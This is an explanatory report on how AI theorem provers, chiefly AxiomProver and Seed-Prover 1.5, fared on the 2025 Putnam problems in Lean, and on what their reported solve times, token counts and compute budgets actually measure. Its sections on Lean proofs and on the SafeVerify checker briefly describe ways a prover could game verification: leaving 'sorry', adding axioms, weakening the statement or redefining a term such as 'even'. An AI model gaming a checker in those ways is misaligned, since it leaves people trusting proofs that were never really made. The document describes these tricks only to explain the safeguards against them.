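# AI theorem provers on the 2025 Putnam competition, during and after the exam

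## The 2025 Putnam exam, Lean proofs and what "time" means

The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, or Putnam, is a yearly exam for undergraduates in the United States, Canada and Mexico. The 86th took place on Saturday 6 December 2025. While students took it, AxiomProver, an AI system built by the startup Axiom Math, attempted the same problems. It proved eight of the twelve before the exam ended and the other four over the following days. It wrote all its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. Developers of several other AI systems have since run them on the same twelve problems and published how long each problem took. Whether these times are evidence of what an AI system gains from more time depends on what the systems received as input and exactly what the developers timed.

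### The exam

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs the Putnam in two sessions of exactly three hours each, with problems A1 to A6 in the morning and B1 to B6 in the afternoon. In the Pacific time zone, the sessions ran from 8 to 11 a.m. and from 1 to 4 p.m., according to MAA's *Putnam Instructions for Supervisors* (2025). Axiom Math used the 4 p.m. Pacific end time as its deadline. Students work alone, on paper, without books, calculators or computers, and the supervisor tells them to present every necessary step of a proof.

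Each problem is worth ten points, for a total of 120. Rutgers' *General information about the Putnam Exam* warns students that there is very little partial credit and that a badly written solution may earn only one or two points. According to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), 4,335 students took part in 2025. The top score was 110, the average was about 10 and the median was 2, so at least half of the entrants earned fewer points than one complete solution is worth. Georgia Tech's *Putnam Competition* says the median is often zero, so a median of 2 was fairly high.

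A problem's number is a rough guide to its difficulty. Rutgers tells students that the first problem of each session is usually much easier than the rest. AxiomProver solved four problems after the deadline: A5, A6, B4 and B6. In the following sections, "the late problems" means these four.

Only enrolled undergraduates may enter, so no AI system has an official Putnam score. The differences in conditions favor AI systems in some ways and students in others. A student divides three hours among six problems, while a team with enough computers can start all six at once. But a student writes for a human reader who will fill in routine steps, while a Lean proof missing one routine step does not count. For 2026, the MAA replaced the three-hour sessions with four ninety-minute sessions. Georgia Tech reports that the MAA attributed the change to the challenges AI poses to the competition's security.

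### What a Lean proof is

Here is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the formal statement, the Lean version of the claim that if the natural numbers a and b are even, so is a + b. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and proved theorems, defines a number as `Even` if it equals r + r for some r. The remaining lines are the proof. They take numbers m and n with a = m + m and b = n + n, give m + n as the number whose double is a + b, and use `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple equations and inequalities in whole numbers, to check the arithmetic. Lean reports an error if `m + n` in the last line is replaced with `m + n + 1`.

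When a file passes, Lean has checked every inference down to a handful of logical axioms, and the theorem is true as stated. But Lean will also compile a file in which the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, though it prints a warning, and a prover could cheat by adding an axiom or weakening the statement. Developers therefore set further conditions. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) counts a problem as solved only if the file compiles cleanly, the statement is unchanged, and an audit of everything the proof relies on finds no `sorry` and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. In *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, Axiom Math published its twelve proofs with a command that rechecks them all using a tool called SafeVerify.

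None of this tests whether the formal statement means the same as the English problem. In Lean, for instance, dividing by zero gives zero, and 2 − 3 is also zero in the natural numbers. A translation that overlooks such conventions can be easier than the original, harder, or false. Translation mistakes are not rare, even when people work with care. PutnamBench is a collection of 672 past Putnam problems that researchers translated into Lean by hand. *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company Logical Intelligence ran its prover on all of them and found 28 whose Lean version did not match the English. The benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28 corrections.

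This matters whenever a system fails to solve a problem. Joseph Myers, a regular on the Lean community's forum, suggested in Zheng's 2025 thread *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours* that failure by strong provers may be a sign of a faulty statement. Seed-Prover 1.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, never solved A5 from the 2025 exam, but another system later proved it from ByteDance's own formal statement, so Seed-Prover's failure was not due to an unprovable statement.

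Formal proofs are long because they must spell out steps that a written proof leaves to the reader. ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) puts the usual expansion at four to ten lines of code for each line of ordinary mathematics. Some of the Putnam proofs seem to expand more than that. For A5, Axiom Math's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes an argument that a person could sketch in a couple of paragraphs, but AxiomProver's version runs to 2,054 lines. In B2, a small lemma stating that a quantity is positive takes more than sixty lines.

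Proof length depends on the prover as well as the problem, so line count is a poor guide to difficulty. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the lengths of four systems' proofs, excluding comments and blank lines. For A1, the counts were 45 lines for Harmonic's prover Aristotle, 365 for the paper's own system, 556 for AxiomProver and 631 for Seed-Prover 1.5.

### Who wrote the statements, and who knew the answers

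In the morning session, A2, A3, A4 and A5 ask contestants to find an answer and prove it correct. A3 asks who wins a game between Alice and Bob. A4 asks for the smallest k such that 2025 real k-by-k matrices can be arranged in a ring where each commutes with its two neighbours and with none of the others. Because these problems don't give the answer, anyone writing a formal statement of them has to decide how to handle it.

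The simplest course is to write the answer into the Lean statement, so that the prover receives "Bob wins" or "k = 3" and only has to prove it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* that most work on formal proving does this. The answer helps more on some problems than on others. It probably helps considerably on A4, because a prover given k = 3 cannot lose hours to a wrong guess. One of Axiom Math's mathematicians began to suspect that k grew with the number of matrices, while a colleague guessed 3 from small cases.

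When a problem statement leaves a blank for the answer, somebody has to inspect what the prover fills in, because it may only restate the question. Lin and colleagues give the example of finding all real x with x² = 4. A prover may answer "the set of x such that x² = 4", and Lean will accept it, since the proof is valid and nothing in the statement requires the answer to be informative. The same could happen with A5, which asks for the sequences that maximise a certain count.

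Little has been published about how the 2025 problems were translated into Lean. According to Axiom Math's account of exam day, an official proctor passed on the problems after each session had begun, so nobody at the company could have prepared Lean statements in advance. For the eight problems solved in time, any translation had to happen within the exam window. The account does not state whether a person or AxiomProver did the translating, or whether the prover had the answers to A2 through A5. Later practice suggests that AxiomProver may have translated the problems itself. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes researchers giving AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language, which the system then translates into Lean. The input files in Axiom Math's *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials* consist of a conjecture in ordinary mathematical notation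 and a one-line instruction to formalize it. But both examples concern research problems from months later, and Axiom Math may have worked differently in December.

Seed-Prover 1.5 starts from a finished Lean statement. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Seed-Prover 1.5* that the formal goal is known in advance, which is consistent with the statement already containing the answer. They do not say who wrote the 2025 statements or how the four problems were handled. Liu and colleagues used ByteDance's statements for Numina-Lean-Agent, so any help from the statements was the same for both systems. This makes them the best-matched pair among the published runs. Liu and colleagues also list solving times for Aristotle but do not state which formal statements Harmonic used.

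MerLean-Prover took its problem statements from PutnamBench, which researchers have used both with the answers supplied and with the answers left blank. Li and colleagues do not say which they chose. Another team worked in Rocq, a different proof checker. According to *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), its statements were machine-translated from the Numina and Axiom Lean versions, along with the English text from the *Putnam Archive*, so they may include any answers those versions contained.

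The *Putnam Archive*, an unofficial website, carries solutions as well as problems, so a system run after the exam could find the solutions online. The Numina and Rocq teams both turned off web search, which prevented this. AxiomProver's eight proofs from exam day did not need this precaution.

### What the reported times measure

"Took two hours" can refer to the time since a problem became public, the length of the successful run, or the total computing time used. Reports on the 2025 Putnam use all three meanings, often without specifying which.

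AxiomProver's headline result is measured by time since the problems were released. It had eight proofs by 16:00 Pacific, at most eight hours after the morning problems came out and three hours after the afternoon ones. Axiom Math also lists a number of minutes for each problem, but these cannot all be times since release. B1 and B5 are among the eight, yet their listed times are 270 and 354 minutes, and the afternoon session lasted only 180. B4 is listed at 112 minutes, but AxiomProver did not solve it until after the session. The minutes for B1 and B5 may be totals across several parallel processes, and the figure for B4 may leave out earlier failed attempts. These are guesses, because Axiom Math does not define the starting point.

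From here on, "solve time" means whatever number of minutes or hours a team reports for a problem, with that uncertainty attached.

Teams measure total work in units that do not convert into one another. Axiom Math counts tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), Liu and colleagues count dollars, and Chen and colleagues count days of use of an H20, a type of Nvidia chip. Chen and colleagues solved eleven problems within nine hours, under a limit of 40 chip-days per problem. Using that full allowance on one problem in nine hours would have kept about 107 chips busy throughout, though most problems may have used far less.

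Adding workers can shorten the clock time of a proof without changing the total work. Suppose a proof breaks into ten independent lemmas, each of which takes a worker one hour. One worker would finish in ten hours and ten workers would finish in one, but the total is ten worker-hours either way, so the cost is the same.

Now suppose that one of the ten lemmas takes five hours instead of one. The total work is fourteen worker-hours, so a single worker needs fourteen hours. Ten workers need five, because nine of them finish after one hour while the tenth works on the long lemma. Hiring ninety more would not shorten the time.

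Workers can also attempt the whole problem separately. If each has a steady chance of success, averaging one proof per ten hours, a lone worker takes ten hours on average to find a proof, and the first of ten workers to succeed takes one. The average total is again ten worker-hours. This holds only if the attempts are independent. If all ten miss the same idea, they all fail after doing ten times the work of one.

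A system's parallel width is the number of attempts or subproblems it handles at once. Chen and colleagues raised it for the Putnam to get proofs sooner, whereas Liu and colleagues ran every operation in sequence. For B6, Liu and colleagues list 180 minutes for ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 and 797 for Numina-Lean-Agent. Seed-Prover 1.5 therefore had its proof sooner after starting, but it did not necessarily do less work.

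Two provers can take about the same time but differ in cost, even without a difference in width. Li and colleagues compared their system, MerLean-Prover, with another prover, OpenGauss, on a set of graduate-level theorems. On one theorem, both took a little under two hours and finished within two minutes of each other, but MerLean-Prover cost $127.28 and OpenGauss cost $27.68. Li and colleagues explain that their system rereads a great deal of stored text, which is quick to process but still adds to the cost.

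Reported dollar figures can be either spending limits or actual costs. Liu and colleagues give "budgets" of about $50 for most problems, $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5, but these are costs. When Myers asked how they had chosen the amounts, the lead author replied that the team had calculated them after finishing the proofs. The exchange is in the forum thread *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*, which Liu opened in 2026. The figures therefore don't show what a smaller or larger spending limit would have achieved.

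Most of the published figures also describe a single success per problem, and a proof that took eight hours might have taken two on another attempt. In the thread *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, which Zhao opened in 2026, Myers argued for many independent attempts at each problem to show how long a system takes on average and how much luck is involved.

AxiomProver proved eight problems by the end of the exam and took days to finish the other four. Each additional hour may have produced less progress than the one before, or those four problems may have been harder.

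## AxiomProver: eight problems by the deadline, four in the days after

Carina Hong founded Axiom Math in March 2025 after leaving a mathematics doctorate at Stanford, according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. On exam day nine months later, the company's staff met for what they called a Putnam-solving party. Axiom Math writes that AxiomProver worked autonomously on the problems that a Putnam proctor passed on, and that the company's mathematicians tried them too.

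"Autonomously" presumably means that nobody gave the system ideas or edited its Lean code. Axiom Math does not say whether people or software made the other decisions that affect how long a problem takes, such as how many computers to assign to it and when to abandon an attempt and start again.

AxiomProver had until Axiom Math's 4 p.m. deadline to solve the morning problems, A1 to A6, five hours longer than students, who had to hand them in at 11 a.m. It may not have needed the extra time for the four it solved. Axiom Math lists 110 minutes for A1, 185 for A2, 165 for A3 and 107 for A4, all about the length of the three-hour student session or less, though it is unclear what these minutes measure. A5 and A6 were still unsolved after the full eight hours.

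### The eight problems solved in time

Two of the eight, A3 and B1, surprised the staff, who had thought them out of reach. A3 is in combinatorics, an area where AI systems had a poor record. B1 is in plane geometry, and AxiomProver had no dedicated geometry software.

A3 describes a game on a string of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, which starts as all zeros. Alice and Bob take turns adding 1 to a digit or subtracting 1 from it, and neither may recreate a string that has already appeared. Whoever cannot move loses. Bob has a simple winning strategy, so a prover can avoid reasoning about the enormous tree of positions that a game like this could involve. In one version, he finds the first nonzero digit in the string Alice leaves and changes it from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. This rule sorts all the strings except the starting one into pairs. Whenever Alice reaches a new string, its partner is still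 unused, so Bob always has a move. Axiom Math says it was a bit lucky that such a simple strategy exists, because it leaves little to keep track of in a Lean proof. AxiomProver's proof is still 1,333 lines long.

In B1, every point of the plane is colored red or green. Whenever three points of one color form a triangle, the center of the circle through them has that color too, and contestants must prove that the whole plane is one color. AxiomProver's proof works with circles and their intersections, and the company's mathematicians had to sketch a diagram to follow it. In Zhao's forum thread, Joseph Myers commented that doing geometry without special software could be a useful measure of how general a prover's methods are. He added that Euclidean geometry is fairly close to the core of Mathlib, so success in geometry does not guarantee success in more remote areas.

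For A4, the problem about a ring of 2025 matrices, AxiomProver used matrices that project three-dimensional space onto a line. Two such projections commute only if their lines are the same or perpendicular. The problem then reduces to finding 2025 different lines through a point, arranged in a ring, with each perpendicular to its two neighbors and to no others. Axiom Math's mathematicians had found three-by-three examples only for rings of up to ten matrices. AxiomProver's listed time is 107 minutes, although it may have had the answer, 3, from the start.

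A2 asks for the best constants in an inequality about the sine function. Axiom Math considers it one of the more approachable problems for people, yet lists 185 minutes for it, much more than for A4. Among the eight problems solved by the deadline, difficulty for people predicts the listed minutes poorly. It better predicts which problems were late. Of the four problems at the hard end of the two sessions (A5, A6, B5 and B6), AxiomProver solved only B5 in time. This is some evidence that the late problems were harder.

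### The proofs and the checker

Axiom Math released all twelve proofs on 8 January 2026, 33 days after the exam. The tool for rechecking them is SafeVerify, which Rute (2025) explained on the Lean forum about three months before the exam. It compares two files, one containing the formal statement with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the other containing everything the prover wrote. SafeVerify rechecks the proof, examines which axioms it uses, and confirms that nothing in the second file has changed the meaning of the statement. For example, a prover could make a theorem about even numbers trivial to prove, without changing its wording, by redefining "even" to include every number. SafeVerify would reject that proof.

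The tool's author uses the name GasStationManager and is one of AxiomProver's two lead developers, according to Axiom Math's team list. This overlap is not much of a concern because the code is public and Rute had already judged the tool better than any official Lean tool for this purpose.

SafeVerify cannot show when AxiomProver found a proof, so the claim that AxiomProver had eight proofs by 4 p.m. on 6 December depends on Axiom Math's own account.

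### How the system works

Axiom Math calls AxiomProver an "autonomous multi-agent ensemble theorem prover", meaning that several AI models, or several copies of one, work on a problem together. The company promised a technical report in January but does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. As of June 2026, the Putnam was still the only benchmark on which Axiom Math had officially reported a result, according to Latent Space's podcast page *Scaling Past Informal AI*.

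The fullest description of AxiomProver is secondhand. ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* appears to be a machine-written summary of an interview with Hong. It gets the name of at least one benchmark wrong, so other details may be inaccurate too. According to ZenML, Axiom Math starts with existing language models, preferably open ones, and trains them further on Lean proofs. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the models attempt proofs and the training rewards those that Lean accepts. To prove a theorem, the system repeatedly breaks the goal into smaller goals and backs up when an approach fails.

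ZenML also reports that the team found "almost no wall" when it gave the system more computing power during a proof. If so, AxiomProver should keep gaining from extra time on hard problems, but ZenML gives no measurements. Ken Ono, the company's founding mathematician, told Axios that AxiomProver had solved some research problems over roughly 24 hours. The longest time listed for a Putnam problem is under nine hours.

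Axiom Math does not say whether AxiomProver worked on several parts of a Putnam problem at once, but its agents worked in parallel on a later project. In November 2026, Mehta reported that they had translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. The agents found many of their own tasks.

### Eight problems or nine

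Some reports credit AxiomProver with nine problems. SingleApi's *AxiomProver AI Achieves Top-Tier Autonomous Success on Putnam Mathematics Competition* (2025), published two days after the exam, stated that the system solved nine during the exam.

Axiom Math's December announcement explains the difference. Blockchain.News' *AxiomProver Solves 9 of 12 Putnam Problems via ThinkyMachines Tinker* (2025) relays a post from 10 or 11 December in which the company said AxiomProver had eight proofs at 3:58 p.m. on exam day and nine by noon the next day. SingleApi seems to have counted the ninth proof as if it came during the exam. Blockchain.News is a cryptocurrency site and a weak source, but its count of eight agrees with what Axiom Math wrote in January.

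Hong has also used the higher count. "We scored 90 out of 120," she told Thought Economics, and said this would have placed AxiomProver above all of the roughly 4,000 people who competed the year before. Ninety points means nine perfect solutions, but a student would have received nothing for a proof finished the next day, so the comparable score is at most 80. Her comparison also leaves out the 2025 contestants, the best of whom scored 110.

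After the last three proofs, AxiomProver had 120 points. ZenML compares this with 110 for the best student and 103 for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes informal proofs. Latent Space gives the same figures but notes that nobody knows what the students or the DeepSeek model would have scored with more time.

According to the December post, AxiomProver had solved only one of the four late problems by noon on 7 December, twenty hours after the deadline. Blockchain.News does not name the problem. If the count was still nine when Axiom Math posted, the other three proofs came on 10 December or later.

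The eighth proof may have arrived at 3:58 p.m., or that may only be when someone counted the proofs. If it arrived then, with a deadline five minutes earlier AxiomProver would have solved seven problems in time and five late.

### Minutes, tokens and lines

Axiom Math lists minutes, tokens and lines of Lean for each proof in its repository. The totals and the last column below are calculated from those figures.

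| Problem | Solved | Minutes | Tokens | Lines of Lean | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A1 | By deadline | 110 | 7 million | 652 | 64,000 |
| A2 | By deadline | 185 | 6 million | 556 | 32,000 |
| A3 | By deadline | 165 | 8 million | 1,333 | 48,000 |
| A4 | By deadline | 107 | 8 million | 960 | 75,000 |
| A5 | Late | 518 | 9.1 million | 2,054 | 18,000 |
| A6 | Late | 259 | 16 million | 588 | 62,000 |
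| B1 | By deadline | 270 | 7 million | 1,386 | 26,000 |
| B2 | By deadline | 65 | 2 million | 417 | 31,000 |
| B3 | By deadline | 43 | 2.9 million | 340 | 67,000 |
| B4 | Late | 112 | 249,000 | 1,061 | 2,000 |
| B5 | By deadline | 354 | 18 million | 1,495 | 51,000 |
| B6 | Late | 494 | 21 million | 1,019 | 43,000 |
| **Eight by deadline** | | **1,299** | **58.9 million** | **7,139** | **45,000** |
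| **Four late** | | **1,383** | **46.3 million** | **4,722** | **34,000** |
| **All twelve** | | **2,682** | **105.2 million** | **11,861** | **39,000** |

AxiomProver spent more minutes on the four late problems than on the other eight combined, averaging 346 per problem against 162. At first sight, this suggests strongly diminishing returns once it had finished the easier problems.

Most of that difference comes from A5 and B6. The other two late problems, A6 and B4, average 186 minutes, slightly more than the average for the eight solved by the deadline. B1 and B5 have longer listed times than A6, even though AxiomProver solved them by the deadline and A6 after it. The token counts separate the two groups even less clearly. B5 took almost twice as many tokens as A5, and more than A6.

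B4 is the strangest entry. AxiomProver missed the deadline on it, yet the listed run used only 249,000 tokens, about an eighth as many as the next lowest, B2. That is roughly 235 tokens per line of the finished proof, compared with about 4,400 to 27,000 for the other eleven problems. A line of Lean is itself perhaps ten to thirty tokens long, so the run had enough tokens to write out the whole proof about ten times, with little left over for exploring ideas that failed.

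A run like that makes sense if AxiomProver started with a good plan, possibly from earlier attempts not included in the count. The number may also be a recording error. Or much of the work may have used no tokens. ZenML describes tools from Axiom Math that repair broken Lean code without a language model, and running them would add minutes but no tokens. It is unclear whether AxiomProver used these tools in December 2025.

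### Why the minutes do not match the clock

The listed times for B1 and B5 are longer than the afternoon session, but B4 was late even though its listed time is short. A6 was also late, even though its listed 259 minutes would have ended at 12:19 p.m., well before the deadline, if they had started with the morning session.

Taken separately, A5 and B6 could fit, with A5 ending at 4:38 p.m. and B6 at 9:14 p.m. But if both did, AxiomProver would have had ten proofs by that evening, and the December post gives only nine at noon the next day. If Blockchain.News relayed the post correctly, at least five of the twelve listed times do not measure time since release.

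Axiom Math has not explained the discrepancy, but it may have added together the times of several processes. Two processes working on B1 at the same time for 135 minutes each would give a listed time of 270 minutes and still finish within the session. For B5, two processes would each have to work for 177 of the 180 available minutes, so there were probably more than two. But adding up processes can only make a listed time longer than the time that actually passed, so it cannot explain why B4 and A6 were late despite their short listed times.

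The token counts give a weak reason to doubt this explanation even for B1 and B5. A1's 7 million tokens in 110 minutes is about 1,060 per second. A single language model usually writes tens of tokens per second, or at most a few hundred. If Axiom Math counted only the text its models wrote, several must have been writing at once during each listed minute, which suggests the minutes are clock time. If it also counted the text they read, one process could reach that rate by rereading long files. Axiom Math does not say which it counted.

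Some of the minutes may also come from reruns. Axiom Math had a month between the exam and the release, and it may have run AxiomProver again on solved problems to get cleaner proofs or more complete records. A rerun of B5 could take 354 minutes even if the original run took 150. Two published accounts of A6 disagree, which is a small sign that the figures come from different times. Axiom Math's January commentary says that A6 took five hours and the second-highest number of tokens. The repository lists 259 minutes, closer to four hours, and puts A6 third in tokens, behind B6 and B5. B5's count may have changed after the commentary was written, or the writer may have misread the table.

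The short times for B4 and A6 are easiest to explain if Axiom Math listed only the successful run. For example, if AxiomProver started B4 at 1 p.m., failed, then started again at 6 p.m. and succeeded 112 minutes later, the solution would be late but the table would still show 112 minutes. A 112-minute run misses the deadline only if it begins after 2:08 p.m., more than an hour after the afternoon problems came out. A 259-minute run on A6 must begin after 11:41 a.m., nearly four hours after the morning problems came out. Either AxiomProver spent the earlier hours on attempts missing from the table, or it had not yet started on these problems.

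If the table omits failed attempts, it could greatly understate the time AxiomProver spent on the four late problems. The listed times for all four total 23 hours, but at noon on 7 December, three of them had been available for at least 23 hours each, or 69 hours altogether. AxiomProver may not have worked on them continuously, so the true total could be anywhere between 23 and 69 hours, or higher if it needed several more days.

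Later papers contain two further errors. Liu and colleagues list AxiomProver's times as 180 minutes for A2 and 254 for B5, but the repository gives 185 and 354. Li and colleagues copied both figures, so their total for AxiomProver is 2,577 minutes instead of 2,682. Liu and colleagues may have mistyped the numbers or used an earlier version of Axiom Math's table. Both B5 times are longer than the afternoon session, so the mismatch with the exam window remains whichever is right.

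### Whether the system stayed the same

The late proofs are evidence about the effect of extra time only if the same system that failed on exam day found them. Myers raised this issue about Numina-Lean-Agent in the thread Liu opened, asking whether the team had frozen its system before the exam, chosen settings once after seeing the problems, or adjusted the settings after watching attempts fail. He thought the last would be much more like a collaboration between people and AI than a solution by AI alone.

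The same question applies to AxiomProver. Its engineers had days to fix a bug, retrain a model or change how the system divided up a goal. AxiomProver could still have written every proof autonomously after such a change, but the late proofs would then reflect better software as well as more time, and the table does not separate the two effects.

### Myers's proposal for repeated attempts

Myers wanted many independent attempts at each problem in order to study approaches as well as times. He wanted several AI systems tested this way, computing power permitting, so that researchers could compare the range of AI solutions with the range human contestants found. He thought this was worth doing even for problems a system can be expected to solve.

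On A4, most of Axiom Math's mathematicians took an algebraic approach, while AxiomProver found a geometric construction. One proof is not enough to tell whether it would usually do so.

Repeated attempts would also help explain why AxiomProver solved some problems only after the deadline. If an unchanged AxiomProver attempted B4 twenty times and succeeded within three hours on twelve of them, its failure to solve B4 during the exam would look like bad luck. If no attempt succeeded within three hours but most did within ten, that would be much better evidence that B4 needed more time.

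Li and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with MerLean-Prover, using four graduate-level theorems instead of Putnam problems. The system proved each theorem in all eight runs. Its times ranged from 0.86 to 2.77 hours on one theorem and from 3.27 to 4.40 hours on another, the Banach–Stone theorem. In a separate pilot run on Banach–Stone, the system kept adding intermediate statements to its plan until it had 58, compared with an average of about 16 in the other runs, and took 17 hours.

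AxiomProver's times may vary more or less than this. If they vary by a similar amount, the single times listed for A5 and B6 are poor estimates of how long it usually takes to solve them. Those two problems account for most of the gap between the late group and the rest.

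## Seed-Prover 1.5: eleven problems in nine hours, one never solved

On 19 December 2025, thirteen days after the exam, ByteDance announced on the Lean forum that Seed-Prover 1.5 had proved eleven of the twelve problems within nine hours. The system never proved A5. ByteDance also explained how it works and how much computing power it could use, which Axiom Math has not done for AxiomProver.

ByteDance published the eleven Lean proofs, so anyone can check them. The proofs do not use `native_decide`, a Lean shortcut that accepts the output of a compiled program instead of checking every step. But the model is private, as team member Zheng Yuan confirmed in a forum thread, so outsiders could not run it again on A5.

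### How the system builds a proof

Seed-Prover 1.5 combines three language models. An informal prover writes a proof in mathematical prose, divided into lemmas. An outline model turns this into a Lean file that states each lemma, with `sorry` in place of its proof, and derives the theorem from the lemmas. A Lean prover then tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof.

Chen and colleagues print an outline for a 1999 Putnam problem, which asks for a proof that a real polynomial that is never negative is a sum of squares of polynomials. The outline has five lemmas. One handles the zero polynomial. Another states that any other such polynomial p equals h²q, where q is positive everywhere. The hardest is probably the claim that a positive polynomial is a sum of two squares. Slightly simplified, it looks like this in Lean:

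```lean
lemma positive_poly_two_squares (q : Polynomial ℝ)
    (hq : ∀ x, 0 < q.eval x) :
    ∃ f g : Polynomial ℝ, q = f ^ 2 + g ^ 2 := by
  sorry
```

If q = f² + g², then p = (hf)² + (hg)², which is the fourth lemma. The fifth rewrites this in the form the problem asks for. Lean can check that the theorem follows from the five lemmas before the system has proved any of them. Once the outline compiles, the Lean prover can work on all five at the same time.

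An outline that compiles can still be useless if one of its lemmas is false or just restates the theorem. ByteDance trained the outline model to avoid both. An outline earned a reward of +1 if it had at least three lemmas, passed Lean's check and got a quality score of at least 0.7 from a language model. Otherwise it earned −1. If the informal prover found even one false lemma, that was enough to reject the outline. Chen and colleagues found that this took less computation than disproving lemmas in Lean.

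The Lean prover alternates between reasoning in prose and using tools to check pieces of Lean code, search Mathlib or run Python. The listed tools do not include web search, which could have found published solutions because the runs took place after the exam. When Lean accepts an intermediate result, the system stores it so the prover does not have to write it again. Each pass is limited to 28 tool calls or 64,000 tokens. If a pass fails, the model can summarize what it tried and start another from the summary.

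Each lemma in an outline gets a budget of 3×3. In the notation of *Seed-Prover* (2025), which describes the system's predecessor, that means three separate attempts with up to three rounds of refinement each, or about nine passes in total.

Revising a proof can work much better than repeatedly starting over. When the earlier system could revise its proofs using Lean's feedback, it solved a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students, with a budget equivalent to at most 256 complete proofs. Without revision, it needed a budget of 8,192 attempts. Each revision depends on the result of the one before, so the revisions cannot all run at once, even with more chips.

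The Lean prover also tries to disprove each lemma. If it disproves one, the outline model revises the outline. If it can neither prove nor disprove a lemma, the system treats that lemma as a new problem, with its own informal proof and outline of smaller lemmas. For the 2025 Putnam, ByteDance limited this process to a depth of four. If that means four rounds of splitting, and every outline had five lemmas that the Lean prover could not settle, there would be 625 lemmas at the lowest level. A successful run would normally need far fewer, because most lemmas would not need to be split that often.

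### The running count

Chen and colleagues give a solve time in hours for each problem. The running total assumes that all twelve runs started together.

| Hours | Problems solved | Running total |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0.5 | A2, B3 | 2 |
| 1 | A1 | 3 |
| 2 | A3, B4 | 5 |
| 3 | B6 | 6 |
| 4 | A4, A6, B5 | 9 |
| 6 | B2 | 10 |
| 9 | B1 | 11 |
| Never | A5 | 11 |

The eleven times add up to 36 hours, so the system could have finished within nine hours only by working on several problems at once. If ByteDance ran the problems at different times, nine hours is the length of the longest single run. Liu and colleagues convert the times to minutes, giving 540 for B1, but the original figures seem to be rounded and are not precise to the minute.

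Seed-Prover 1.5 solved nine problems in the first four hours and two of the remaining three in the next five. With so few problems left, it could not have kept up its earlier pace.

AxiomProver's deadline left eight hours for the morning problems and three for the afternoon ones. Within those limits, Seed-Prover 1.5, like AxiomProver, would have solved eight problems if it had started each session's problems as soon as they came out and already had Lean statements for them. Its eight would have included A6, B4 and B6 instead of AxiomProver's B1, B2 and B5. B6 took three hours, so it would only just have counted.

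Seed-Prover 1.5's times are evidence that the problems AxiomProver solved late were not simply harder for any prover. Seed-Prover 1.5 averaged three hours on A6, B4 and B6, compared with about 3.4 hours on the eight problems that AxiomProver solved by its deadline. Only A5 was hard for both provers. B2 took Seed-Prover 1.5 six hours, but AxiomProver solved it in 65 minutes, one of its shortest listed times.

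The longest runs did not produce the longest proofs. Liu and colleagues count 849 lines in Seed-Prover's proof of B1, which took nine hours, and 2,594 in its proof of B6, which took a third of that time. Much of the time on B1 presumably went into lemmas and outlines that were left out of the final proof.

### Forty chip-days per problem

ByteDance allowed up to 40 H20 chip-days per problem, four times its limit on PutnamBench. Chen and colleagues do not say how much they increased the parallel width, or whether they used the increase to work on more lemmas at once, try more competing outlines, or both.

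Using the full limit on one problem would take 40 days on a single chip, or nine hours on about 107 chips. Using it on all twelve problems in nine hours would take about 1,280 chips.

These are upper limits, and the short runs almost certainly used far less. ByteDance would have needed 1,920 chips to use 40 chip-days on B3 in half an hour. With 107 chips, B3 would have taken about 2.2 chip-days. Chen and colleagues do not report how many chip-days any problem actually took.

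According to ByteDance's announcement of *Seed-Prover 1.5*, running the Lean prover alone on a problem with an 8×8 budget takes about 0.4 GPU-days on average. If those are also H20 days, the limit of 40 chip-days would allow roughly 100 such runs. At the same rate, a 3×3 budget for one lemma takes about an hour and twenty minutes on one chip. A lemma that the prover fails to settle would take longer, because the average includes runs that succeeded early. Even so, the limit could cover several hundred lemmas, before subtracting the compute used by the informal prover and the outline model.

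### Why the A5 run may have stopped

Chen and colleagues mark A5 with an X in their results. They do not say how long the system worked on it or why it stopped. It may have reached the depth limit or used up its 40 chip-days, or ByteDance may have shut it down. Judging whether more time would have helped requires knowing which of these happened.

The system could have reached the depth limit with little computation. Suppose each outline contained four easy lemmas and one that the Lean prover could not settle, and splitting the hard lemma produced the same mix each time. After four rounds, the system would have tried only 20 lemmas, and the Lean prover might have used 30 to 60 of the 960 chip-hours allowed. More time would not have helped unless the system started again with a new outline.

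On PutnamBench, when a search reached depth four without a proof, ByteDance restarted it from the top with the lemmas already proved, extending the total depth to eight. Chen and colleagues mention only the limit of four for the 2025 problems, so A5 may have had four times the computing allowance of a PutnamBench problem but only half the search depth.

If the run instead used up its 40 chip-days, a larger budget might have produced a proof. The system took up to 53 hours on some PutnamBench problems.

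ByteDance could also have ended the run after about nine hours, when B1 was finished. It had allowed more time on the 2025 IMO, where Seed-Prover 1.5 took 16.5 hours to prove the first problem, with the same depth limit and about half the computing allowance per problem. If A5 got only nine hours, the failure doesn't show whether the system would have proved it in another seven and a half.

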